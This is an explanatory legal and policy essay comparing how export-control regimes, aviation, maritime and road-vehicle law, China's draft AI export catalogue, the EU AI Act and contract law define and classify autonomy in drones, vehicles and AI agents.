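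The annex defines range as the greatest distance the drone can fly one way on full tanks, at its most fuel-efficient speed and height and with no wind. It defines payload as everything the drone can carry that does not keep it flying, including a surveillance drone's removable cameras and any bombs.

Suppose a company wants to export a drone that carries 400 kilograms of cameras and missiles, holds 300 kilograms of fuel and can fly 900 kilometres. Its crew's radio link reaches only 150 kilometres.

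1. The drone's range is 900 kilometres, because the annex tells officials to ignore limits imposed by data links.
2. Its payload as sold is 400 kilograms, which seems to put it in Category II.
3. Officials must also consider whether the buyer could trade range for payload. This drone flies about three kilometres on each kilogram of fuel. If the buyer replaced 100 kilograms of fuel with cargo, the payload would rise to 500 kilograms and the range would fall to 600 kilometres.

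The drone therefore belongs in Category I if its airframe can hold the extra cargo. The calculation would be the same whether a pilot flew the drone by hand, an autopilot followed a stored route or software picked the targets, so a better autopilot would not normally change the result. The annex also leaves the radio link out of the calculation, which in effect allows for the drone one day flying beyond its operator's reach.

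The regime and the Pentagon's directive can consequently rank the same drones in almost opposite order:

| Drone | Who or what selects the target | Treatment under the missile regime |
|---|---|---|
| Reaper | The crew | Category I |
| Harpy | The munition | Category II, because it can cover 500 kilometres with a small warhead |
| Short-range FPV drone with lock-on | The pilot | Below the range threshold |
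| The same FPV drone with software that picks targets | The drone | Below the range threshold |

This order makes sense for the regime's original purpose. Its founders were concerned with nuclear weapons, and 500 kilograms was roughly the weight of a simple warhead. They were not trying to control drones that carry a three-kilogram charge and select which truck to attack.

The Wassenaar Arrangement controls smaller civilian drones according to how long they can fly. Its entry has long covered drones that are designed for controlled flight out of the operator's sight and can stay up for an hour. Half an hour is enough if the drone can also take off and fly steadily in gusts of about 46 kilometres an hour. Exporters can measure both endurance and wind speed with simple instruments. The notes to the entry define an operator as someone who "initiates or commands" the flight, so a person who only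 launches the drone counts as one. The drafters therefore did not have to distinguish remotely piloted drones from those that fly themselves.

### Entries that mention autonomy

A few entries do refer to autonomy or remote control, and most of them treat the two as alternatives.

The missile regime has a separate entry for drones that could spread chemical or biological agents. It applies to drones below the 300-kilometre threshold if they have a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres, or if someone has designed or modified them to take one. The drone must also have one of two abilities:

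- "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability"
- "controlled flight out of the direct vision range involving a human operator"

The entry covers a crop-spraying drone with a 30-litre tank if it can follow a route by itself or if a farmer can steer it when it is out of sight. It excludes sprayers that a person can fly only by hand and within sight, as well as model aircraft made for recreation or competition. To classify a sprayer, the exporter has to measure the tank and find out whether the drone has either capability, which a test flight with water in the tank would settle in most cases. The classification does not depend on what the drone is aiming at or whether a person chose the target.

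Wassenaar's entry on unmanned submersibles similarly covers both vehicles that steer themselves and vehicles that people can steer from a distance. The American version, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List* (2012), covered untethered vehicles designed to set their own course relative to any geographical reference "without real-time human assistance". It also covered untethered vehicles with an acoustic data or command link, or an optical one of sufficient range.

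The same list was more lenient towards submersibles on a cable. It covered them only if they were designed for depths of more than 1,000 metres and had certain thrusters or a fibre-optic data link. An untethered vehicle that decided its own course qualified at any depth, so autonomy did make some difference here. An exporter can test for it at sea by switching off the link, pushing the vehicle off course and seeing whether it steers back. It is less clear whether a vehicle decides its own course if it follows waypoints loaded before the dive. It has no real-time help, but a lawyer could argue that the person who chose the waypoints decided the course. It seems better to say that the vehicle does, since it still has to work out how to reach each point through a current.

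A neighbouring entry uses "autonomously" in a different sense, for submersibles with crews on board. These "operate autonomously" if they can cruise under water without a support ship or a base.

For mechanical arms, Wassenaar does separate remote operation from other kinds of control. Its definition of a "robot" requires a manipulating mechanism that a user can reprogram, either with a computer or by guiding it through a movement that it then repeats. The definition excludes mechanisms that are "only manually/teleoperator controllable". This exclusion would probably not cover the nut-turning arm in Sheridan and Verplank's report, because a computer controlled some of its movements.

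The word "only" makes this a test of capability, so an arm that can repeat a stored movement still meets the definition even if its owner always steers it by hand. An exporter can check by recording a movement and seeing whether the arm repeats it without anyone at the controls. Being a robot is not enough to require a licence, because the relevant entries add physical conditions, such as resistance to a stated dose of radiation. Some purely remote arms are also controlled. A nuclear suppliers' list covers manipulators that can work through 0.6 metres or more of the shielding wall around radioactive material, a condition an official can check by measuring.

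The US Munitions List, which governs American military exports, comes closer to a rule about targets. Its 2013 revision covered flight-control systems that let drones swarm, meaning that they interact to avoid collisions and stay together or, if armed, to coordinate their targeting. An exporter can test for collision avoidance by blocking one drone's path and watching whether the others adjust. Coordinated targeting is harder to demonstrate, but the exporter still has to show only whether the drones divide targets among themselves. If a pilot picked five trucks and five drones divided them up, the drones would fit the description, although the Pentagon would class them as semi-autonomous.

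All these tests are easier to apply than "selects targets" because their results, such as whether a tank holds 30 litres, do not depend on the mission. Whether a person has selected a target can depend on the orders, the size of the search area and how many other vehicles are in it, none of which are known when the drone is shipped.

### The American change of 2025

In 2025 the Trump administration reinterpreted the missile regime so that officials licensing exports of large drones would treat them more like crewed military aircraft than like missiles. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* quotes a 3 September note in which the State Department told congressional committees that the change would help it "adjudicate foreign defense sales requests more efficiently". An unnamed official told Reuters that the change would make the United States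 "the premier drone provider" instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China.

The change did not alter the annex, so a Reaper still exceeds both thresholds, but American officials no longer start from a strong presumption of refusal. A partner can reinterpret the guidelines in this way because the regime is voluntary, though other partners may then feel free to do the same for their own products.

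The United States had already loosened its export policy in 2020 by deciding to treat some Category I drones as Category II if they could not exceed 800 kilometres an hour. A Reaper flies far slower than that, and a Tomahawk cruise missile somewhat faster. *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports*, a New Paradigms Forum speech defending the policy, called the regime "gravely out of date" for many drones.

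The complaint is partly fair, because the annex puts a reusable reconnaissance drone and a single-use cruise missile in the same category if they can carry the same load the same distance. But speed and resemblance to a crewed aircraft measure autonomy no better than range does. An update that let a Reaper choose its own targets would make it more like a Harpy without changing its speed or its ability to return.

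### China's thresholds for agents

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to a catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that has translated an earlier version, the catalogue has one list of prohibited exports and a much longer list of restricted ones.

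The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. Until the final version takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or pass control of it to a foreign owner.

One case behind the proposal was Manus, an agent developed in China by a company that moved to Singapore in 2025. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an article in the Chinese magazine *Nanfengchuang*, reports that Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese authorities prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was over.

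According to Rong, the draft identifies the agent technology it would restrict by performance. Meeting any one of these rows would be enough:

| Ability | Scale | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Breaks a task into a chain of at least 20 subtasks | At least 80% accuracy in the breakdown and 90% success in the subtasks |
| Coordination | At least 60 agents working at once | No more than twice a single agent's time, with at least 85% consistency |
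| Tool use | At least 200 outside tools | At least 90% accuracy in choosing tools, and 90% success when combining three or more |

A further set of conditions covers systems that make decisions in real time. Such a system must plan at least 20 steps deep or run at least 10 agents at once. It must also control at least 10 units with a delay of no more than 200 milliseconds and beat 90 per cent of people on standard game benchmarks. Rong associates this set with military technology but thinks it could also cover the software behind computer players of *StarCraft II*. The games themselves would not need a licence.

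China's draft rules would first test whether agent technology meets the performance criteria, then ban its export if its special or main use is in defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work. *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (Yuyuan Tantian, 2026), a commentary from a state-media account, explains that the same technology can face stricter rules depending on where it is used and whom it serves.

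None of the reported criteria measures whether a person approves the agent's actions or can stop them, even though the commerce ministry told reporters that one aim of the controls is to keep AI under human control. An agent that divides an office move into 25 tasks and waits for a manager's approval before each one could meet the planning criterion. An agent that carries out a 15-step plan without consulting anyone would not, though it could still qualify through its tools or its work with other agents. In Scharre and Horowitz's terms, the thresholds measure the software's sophistication and give little information about the person's role.

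The ministry says most of the newly listed technologies have specific technical indicators, and Yuyuan Tantian stresses objective, quantifiable standards. Some of these numbers are hard to establish. An official can count an agent's tools fairly easily, but whether the agent has completed 20 subtasks depends on what counts as a subtask. "Book the flights" could be one subtask, or five if the agent separately searches, compares, chooses, pays and saves the receipt. An accuracy rate also depends on the test. The same agent might choose the right tool 95 per cent of the time on simple office work and 70 per cent of the time on laboratory work, so an exporter needs to know which tasks officials will use. Yuyuan Tantian reports that the companies consulted now most want to know whether clearer operating guidance will follow.

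The controls apply to moving technology out of China, so they would not affect much of what foreigners do with Chinese AI. Installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, but offering access to it through a programming interface would not, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reports. A customer in Berlin could apparently use a restricted model through such an interface to carry out tasks on German websites without the model being exported.

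### What a later software update changes

The best argument for physical thresholds is that two competent engineers who measure the same drone should get nearly the same answer. A manufacturer cannot shorten the drone's range by changing a menu setting or promising how crews will use it. The trade between fuel and cargo leaves some room for judgment, but officials can check the calculation from the design.

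Software can make a drone autonomous without changing its size, fuel or payload. Ukrainian engineers already add terminal guidance to first-person-view (FPV) drones with cheap modules. A government could approve the export of a remotely piloted drone, or the export might not need approval, and the buyer could add target-selection software a month later.

The missile regime deals with part of this problem. Its annex covers long-range drones, software specially designed or modified to coordinate their subsystems, and software for converting a crewed aircraft into a drone in either of the regime's main categories. The drafters therefore foresaw that new software could remove the need for a pilot on board. A drone's export licence automatically extends to later bug fixes only if they do not otherwise enhance the drone's "capability and/or performance". An update that let an exported drone choose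 its own targets could hardly count as a bug fix. If the update matched a software entry, the supplier would need a new licence, much as the Pentagon requires new reviews after some updates.

These provisions do little to control small drones, because the software entries mostly cover software for drones already on the list. The annex also exempts software in the public domain and mass-market software that customers can install themselves. The recognition software reported in Russia's V2U, for example, is widely available. If the buyer's own engineers write the update, there is no export to license.

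Governments could try to list autonomy directly, but they would have to decide how to word the entry. The annex already defines three phrases that show the difficulty:

- Equipment is "specially designed" for a purpose only if it has no other function or use. Software that recognises trucks would rarely qualify, since it can also count traffic.
- Equipment is "designed or modified" for a purpose if its maker gave it properties that suit that purpose, even if it has other uses. This would cover a drone sold with target selection built in, but not one whose buyer adds it later.
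- Equipment is "capable of" a purpose if it is suitable, even if nobody has configured it for that purpose. This could cover almost any drone with a good camera and processor.

The UN negotiators argued over "designed to" and "capable of" for similar reasons. The broader phrase, "capable of", would cause more problems in an export rule, because thousands of companies sell cameras, processors and drones, and officials would have to examine many harmless sales.

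Physical thresholds are therefore worth keeping to limit a drone's range and the damage it can do, which matters whether a person or the machine chooses the target. But they are a poor way to stop autonomy from spreading. The submersible entry shows that an export list can include a test of autonomy if the test names one function and an inspector can try that function with the link switched off. This test works for navigation because everyone can agree on where the vehicle was supposed to go. To test target selection, the inspector would also have to know which targets a person had already chosen.

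## How civil rules separate remote from automated aircraft, ships and cars

European drone law distinguishes remote from autonomous flight by whether the remote pilot can still intervene. In road law, the distinction depends mostly on whether anyone has to be watching. Shipping regulators cover both remote control and autonomy in one code, so they seldom have to choose between them.

### Aircraft: whether the pilot can intervene

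The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN body that sets standards for civil flight. Its *Manual on Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* defines an autonomous aircraft as an unmanned one "that does not allow pilot intervention in the management of the flight". It defines an autonomous operation as one in which a remotely piloted aircraft flies without such intervention. The manual marks both terms as having no official status.

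Under the EU's binding definition, published in its legal database EUR-Lex (2025), an operation is autonomous when an unmanned aircraft flies "without the remote pilot being able to intervene". If a pilot loads a route into a survey drone and watches the whole flight without touching the controls, the operation is autonomous under ICAO's wording, read literally, because nobody intervened, but not under the EU's, because the pilot could have.

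ICAO first used the term "autonomous aircraft" for aircraft its rules did not cover. ANAC's *autonomous aircraft*, a glossary entry from Brazil's aviation regulator, quotes a 2011 ICAO circular that excluded fully autonomous aircraft and unmanned balloons. ICAO considered a remote pilot essential for an aircraft to behave predictably around other traffic and air traffic control.

In the EU, whether a drone counts as autonomous affects what permission it needs. According to *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), a page from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), autonomous drones may not fly in the "open" category, for low-risk flights that need no prior authorisation. They may fly in the two stricter categories, where officials can check the technology properly.

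The same page, unlike the regulation, describes an autonomous drone as one that uses artificial intelligence to cope with unforeseen emergencies without a pilot. A simple drone with a stored route and no radio receiver is autonomous only under the regulation, while a drone with very capable AI and a pilot who can override it is autonomous only under the page's description. The regulation should prevail because it is the law. The agency was probably describing what a drone would need to fly safely without a pilot.

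### When the radio fails

If an aircraft is autonomous when it flies without pilot intervention, an ordinary drone becomes autonomous when it loses its link. Shively (2017), in *Autonomy and Automation*, a working paper for ICAO's panel on remotely piloted aircraft, pointed out that ICAO's manual had accidentally excluded lost-link flights because it put autonomous operations outside its scope. Yet six of the manual's chapters discuss what to do when the link fails.

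Shively's solution was to classify a system by how predictable its software is, as well as by whether the pilot can intervene. A system that follows preset rules and always gives the same output for the same input is automated, whether or not anyone can intervene. A system whose behaviour cannot be reliably predicted is autonomous if the pilot cannot intervene, and an example of "human/autonomy teaming" if the pilot can. A drone that flies home by a fixed procedure therefore remains automated after its radio fails.

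This distinction works well for a simple autopilot and less well for a neural network. After training ends, a network looks automated because it usually gives the same output for the same picture, but it can also look autonomous because engineers may be unable to predict its output for a new picture.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) addresses the most common case in *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, which states that a pre-programmed emergency procedure, such as an automatic return home after a lost link, is not an autonomous operation. This exception isn't in the definition itself, but it is sensible, because without something like it a drone in the EU's "open" category would become a prohibited kind of drone the moment its radio failed. NATO's 1973 definition treats lost communications in the opposite way.

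The British guidance doesn't settle how to classify a delivery drone that loses its control link and continues to the customer. The manufacturer could call this a pre-programmed response to an emergency. A regulator could reply that the drone is just carrying out its ordinary mission without anyone able to stop it.

### American drones with supervisors instead of pilots

Most commercial drones in the United States need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's sight, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed rules, known as Part 108, that would make such flights routine. Congress gave the FAA until 7 December 2026 to issue the final version. The White House had been reviewing that version since 10 July and had not finished by 3 December, according to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

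The FAA's proposed drone rule, Part 108, would replace the pilot with two jobs, according to the agency's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, and a flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. The preamble, as quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025), proposes to "shift certain operating responsibilities from individuals to organizations", so the company would have to make sure its staff are competent.

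Flight coordinators would not be allowed a joystick, throttle or rudder pedals, but they could use buttons or a touchscreen for simple commands, such as changing height, speed or heading. A coordinator could oversee several drones at once if the manufacturer's instructions permitted it. According to DroneXL, a drone could fly with nobody monitoring it if the manufacturer satisfied the FAA that it needed no coordinator.

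The FAA received more than 3,000 comments. Some commenters argued that the ban on manual control would remove a safety backstop and ground businesses that rely on skilled pilots, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). Their concern is reasonable for the unusual cases in which steering by hand is the best response. The FAA argues that these drones rely mainly on technology for safe flight, so the rules should assign most of the pilot's functions to that technology.

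A ban on joysticks does not make a flight autonomous in the European sense, because a coordinator who can turn the drone with a touchscreen can still intervene. The EU definition refers to a "remote pilot", a role the American proposal abolishes. But ICAO's *Frequently used terms* describes a remote pilot as someone who has essential duties and manipulates the flight controls "as appropriate", so someone who presses a button to change the heading probably qualifies, whatever their job title. A drone with no coordinator is more likely to count as autonomous.

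### Ships: one code for both

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping body, began studying how its rules would apply to autonomous ships in 2018, as U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) recounts. For that study it used four degrees of autonomy:

1. Some processes are automated, and seafarers on board are ready to take control.
2. People control the ship from elsewhere, with seafarers on board.
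3. People control the ship from elsewhere, with no seafarers on board.
4. The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

The two middle degrees both cover remotely controlled ships and differ only in whether a crew is on board. A ship can therefore move up the "autonomy" scale because its crew went ashore, even though its software makes no more decisions than before. The IMO also accepted that a ship might operate at more than one degree during a voyage.

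In May 2026 the IMO adopted a safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous ships. The code applies to cargo ships and is meant to make them as safe as conventional ones, according to the IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. It took effect on 1 July but is not yet mandatory. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 that would take effect in January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026).

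The code covers both remotely controlled and autonomous ships, even with a crew on board. NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which analyses an advanced draft, reports that the draft defined autonomous ships as those with equipment or systems "designed and proved to be controlled without human assistance or interaction". The word "proved" is useful because a shipowner would have to demonstrate the ability as well as intend it. But "equipment or systems" could mean anything from the navigation of the whole ship to one self-running pump, so someone still has to specify which function is autonomous.

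Putting both in one code makes that question less urgent. A ship might steer itself across an ocean and then hand over control to a person ashore for the approach to port. Separate codes would require its owner to know exactly when the ship passed from one code to the other, whereas a single code requires the owner to show that each arrangement, and the handover between them, is safe enough.

The IMO also kept a person in charge, giving the master overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board, according to PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026). The FAA's proposal does almost the reverse, moving duties away from the individual.

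### The SAE levels

Most discussion of automated cars uses a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale concerns the "dynamic driving task", which is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns or helps briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
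| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road throughout |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Need not watch, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and gets itself to safety if something fails | Need not take over |
| 5 | As level 4, wherever a person could drive | Need not take over |

The largest legal step is between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 car and a level 3 car may steer themselves down the same motorway in exactly the same way, but only the person in the level 3 car may read a book instead of watching the road. The manufacturer assigns the level according to how it designed the feature to work, without any measurement by SAE, much as the Pentagon classifies some weapons by intended use.

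SAE's scale rates one feature performing one task, so it avoids part of the objection that led American defence scientists to reject levels for whole drones. The same car can have a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and a level 2 feature for city streets.

Under SAE's levels of driving automation, a person who steers a car from an office is its driver, and the car can be at level 0 while they steer it. Remote operation is not itself a level. SAE advises against the word "autonomous", partly because a vehicle that depends on communication with others is better described as cooperative.

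### Britain's test and Germany's supervisor

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines a vehicle as travelling autonomously when equipment in the vehicle controls its motion and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention in the driving of the vehicle".

A vehicle passes the British Act's self-driving test only if its makers intend one of its features to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. The test combines intention and capability, while the American directive on weapons relies heavily on intention and the UN Chair's text on capability. A car fails the British test if its maker tells drivers to keep watching, even if it could probably drive itself, or if its maker promises full self-driving but cannot deliver it.

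The Act creates a new role, the "user-in-charge", for a person who sits where they could control the car while an authorised feature drives it. A user-in-charge generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives, but must take over if the car issues a "transition demand" and allows enough time. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed company must oversee the journey. The government has been bringing the Act into force in stages and planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

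Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow cars with no driver in approved areas. Each car needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the autonomous function from outside the car and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. For example, if roadworks block the lane and the only way past is over a solid line, the car can propose crossing the line but must wait for the supervisor's approval. The supervisor doesn't steer and doesn't have to watch continuously.

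German law also has a lost-link rule. If the connection to the supervisor breaks, the car must put itself into a "minimal-risk condition", which normally means stopping somewhere safe with its hazard lights on. This rule suits cars much better than aircraft, which cannot stop at the roadside.

A separate German regulation, in force since December 2025 for a five-year trial, covers remote driving and treats the person at the control station as the driver. In Las Vegas, for example, staff of the Berlin company Vay drive empty rental cars to customers by remote control, and the customers then drive themselves.

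### Remote driving against remote assistance

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes over a communications link. In remote assistance, the car drives itself, and a person gives it information or advice when it is stuck. For example, a robotaxi that meets a badly parked lorry might send pictures to an assistant, who advises whether to wait or go round. The assistant may also draw a path on the screen, but the car still controls its own steering and speed, and should not follow the path if a cyclist appears on it.

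A one-second delay in the communications link does little harm when a remote operator is answering a query from a stationary car, but it could be fatal when the operator is driving the car and has to brake. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 14 metres in that second.

A remote assistant can still cause an accident without touching the controls. Suppose the car prompts the assistant to say whether a bus ahead is letting children off, the assistant wrongly answers no, and the car drives past. Legally, the car was driving, so a rule based only on who steered would not account for the assistant's mistake.

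Companies have published few figures on how often their cars need remote help. Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, said in November 2023 that its cars were receiving remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time in complex urban areas. Cruise told CNBC that a car started a remote assistance session every four to five miles, though many cars solved the problem before anyone looked, and that one assistant covered 15 to 20 cars. Cruise has since closed its robotaxi service.

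Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The ratio on the road depends on how many cars are out, but the assistants could not watch every car continuously.

Markey asked mainly about where these people work. At a Senate hearing that month, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, confirmed that some were in the Philippines. Markey objected that their information could be out of date by the time they acted on it and that the arrangement could create cybersecurity risks. Waymo answered that they advise the cars and do not drive them. This answers the concern about delay well but addresses security less well, since an intruder may be able to cause harm by giving a car bad advice, without steering it.

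The Law Commission of England and Wales advised in 2023 that Britain should prohibit remote driving from abroad, because the police would struggle to act against a driver in another country. This concern is weaker for remote assistance, as long as a company within the authorities' reach is answerable for the car. California's Department of Motor Vehicles drafted rules in 2025 that set separate training requirements for remote drivers and remote assistants.

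### One robotaxi, two answers

A robotaxi might drive itself, call an assistant when it is stuck, and stop if the assistant tells it to. Applying drone law to such a car shows how much the tests for drones and cars differ, though no court would do so.

| Vehicle | EU drone definition | British road definition |
|---|---|---|
| Car that a person steers over a video link | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
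| Self-driving car with a person watching throughout, ready to brake | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| Robotaxi that asks for advice and that staff can order to stop | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Vehicle on a stored route with no link and nobody watching | Autonomous | Autonomous |

The robotaxi in the third row is autonomous under the British definition, because nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately, but not under the EU drone definition, because a person is able to intervene. German law requires an autonomous car to have a supervisor who can switch off its driving function, so a car that meets this requirement would not count as autonomous under the EU drone definition.

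The Pentagon's test differs from both, since neither a watching operator nor a veto stops a weapon from counting as autonomous.

The aviation test is easier to check because an inspector can send a command and see whether the drone obeys. It is harder to check whether someone is monitoring a car "with a view to immediate intervention", because that depends on instructions, shift patterns and what people do at their desks. The staffing ratio helps, since one person assigned to 43 cars can't be watching all of them, but a ratio of one person to two cars would be much harder to classify.

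The aviation test is a weaker guide to safety than the British one. A flight with a stop button counts as non-autonomous even if the person holding the button isn't paying attention. The British test depends on whether the vehicle relies on someone's attention to stay safe, which is what a passenger or pedestrian would want to know.

### Who answers for the driving

Police have usually enforced traffic law by penalizing drivers, but a driverless car has no driver to penalize. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and could not write a ticket. Since July 2026, California police have been able to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance, which is a report to the regulator rather than a fine.

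Under Britain's Act, a company must accept responsibility for how a car drives before the car can be authorised, and regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation. Where there is no user-in-charge, the licensed operator also has duties, including dealing with breakdowns. Under an earlier Act, from 2018, a person injured by a car that was driving itself can claim from the insurer without first proving which company was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

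In Germany, the registered keeper of an automated car is liable for most injuries it causes, as with an ordinary car, and must also insure the technical supervisor. The keeper of a robotaxi will usually be a company. A remote driver, by contrast, is still a driver and can be personally at fault.

Under these rules, liability depends partly on what a company has its remote staff do. A person who steers the car from an office may be liable as the driver, but if that person only gives guidance when the car's software prompts for it, the company is mainly responsible for the driving. A company might therefore prefer to call its staff remote drivers to protect itself, or assistants to advertise a self-driving car. Job titles will not settle who is responsible, so regulators need records of the commands staff sent and what the car did in response.

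## How civilian law now classifies AI agents

Transport regulators can attach their rules to a vehicle, its keeper or the company that runs it. An AI agent that orders office supplies or sorts job applications involves no vehicle to register, and neither the EU nor the United States seems to have a general legal category for such agents. Several laws still apply to them because legislators wrote those laws for automated software of all kinds. Some depend on how independently the software works, some on whether a person reviewed what it did, and others on how much weight people gave to its output.

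### Almost any independence will do

The EU's AI Act covers only "AI systems", which by its definition are "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act's preamble explains this as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets that wording. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

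On the Commission's reading, the threshold for independence is very low. Software meets it even if a person supplies every input by hand, as long as the software then produces an output that nobody controlled manually or specified exactly. A chatbot that drafts one email for its user to check therefore meets it, and so does an agent that writes and sends 300 emails overnight. The guidelines exclude only systems designed to work solely with full manual involvement, such as, presumably, a program that just relays a remote driver's steering commands to a car.

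The definition also requires an AI system to "infer" how to generate its outputs, which is the main way it separates AI from other software. Software that only executes rules people have written does not qualify. An accounting program that pays every invoice under €1,000 could therefore run for years without human intervention and still not be an AI system, while a chatbot that waits for its user before every step is one.

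The inference requirement also has an uncertain boundary. The European Commission's guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate established optimisation methods, and give linear and logistic regression as examples. Logistic regression is a standard way to calculate credit scores, and the Act lists credit scoring among its high-risk uses. A lender could therefore argue that its scoring software is too simple to count as AI. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had already complained about an earlier version of the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), and its complaint seems fair on this point.

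### What the AI Act requires of an agent

Nearly every agent is an AI system, so the definition does little to distinguish one agent from another. The duties depend mainly on what people use the system for. An agent that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk even if it stops after each CV, while one that orders printer paper is not, even if it works for days without supervision.

A customer can also change an agent's classification. Under Article 25, a business that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market. If a company buys a general-purpose agent to book meeting rooms, a manager might make this change with a single typed instruction to rank job applicants.

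For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 does not generally require anyone to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act does not define levels of autonomy, so a provider has to judge how much oversight a more autonomous agent needs.

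These duties do not apply yet because an amending regulation postponed them. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* says the regulation was published on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later. The original general date for the duties was 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

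AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, points out that this delay does not apply to providers of systems that deal directly with people. These providers must generally design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table would normally have to make clear that it is an AI, whether or not its user is listening to the call.

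The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army and a bank license the same general-purpose model, the army's use can fall outside the Act while the bank's is still covered. The Act's threshold for autonomy is low, but a military system that meets it is covered only if someone also uses that system for civilian work.

### Contracts that nobody reviewed

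American contract law has dealt with unsupervised software since 1999. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, is a model text that each state can enact. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

The Uniform Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to messages, in whole or in part, "without review or action by an individual". In an example from the drafters' comments, a customer orders books through a website and the bookseller's computer takes and confirms the order. This forms a contract even though no employee has looked at the order. Two electronic agents can also make a contract with each other, even if nobody on either side knew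 about the terms.

The drafters needed a rule because a contract traditionally requires intention, and a computer that accepts an order has none. They decided that the intention comes from the people who program and use the machine. An electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for what it does.

The drafters also foresaw something like today's agents. They wrote in their comments that, within the useful life of the Act, software might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", by learning from experience and rewriting its own instructions. Courts could then interpret the definition to take account of the new abilities. The drafters did not create a separate category for such software or suggest when a program would count as autonomous.

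Whether an AI agent meets the definition of an electronic agent makes little difference for most purchases. Suppose a café owner tells an agent to buy ten chairs. If the owner approves the order on a screen, they have made the contract in the ordinary way. If the agent orders without asking, it is an electronic agent, and the owner is normally still bound. Classifying the agent this way removes a possible objection to the contract but does not impose an extra duty on the owner.

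An agent that orders 1,000 chairs is a harder case. The Uniform Act allows a person to undo some mistakes made with another party's electronic agent, for example if a website gave a customer no chance to correct a mistyped quantity. This rule protects people from their own slips and does not clearly cover a mistake by the buyer's agent. The general law of mistake may help, but it developed around errors in what people believed, and the café owner had no belief about the 1,000 chairs.

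UNCITRAL, the UN's trade-law commission, addressed this problem more directly in a model law on automated contracting, adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. The user cannot avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected.

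Under an optional article, the seller may not rely on the agent's order if the café owner could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. A seller who can see that the customer is a small café should probably question an order for 1,000 chairs. An order for 14 would look normal, so the owner would have to pay. The rule depends on what each side could reasonably have expected, so a court does not have to decide how autonomous the agent was.

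The UN text defines an automated system as a computer system that can act "without the necessary review or intervention" of a human. UNCITRAL explains that because of the word "necessary", a system still meets the definition when somebody oversees it. An agent that could place orders alone therefore counts even if a manager checks each one. The American definition depends more on how people use the software, since it refers to a program "used independently".

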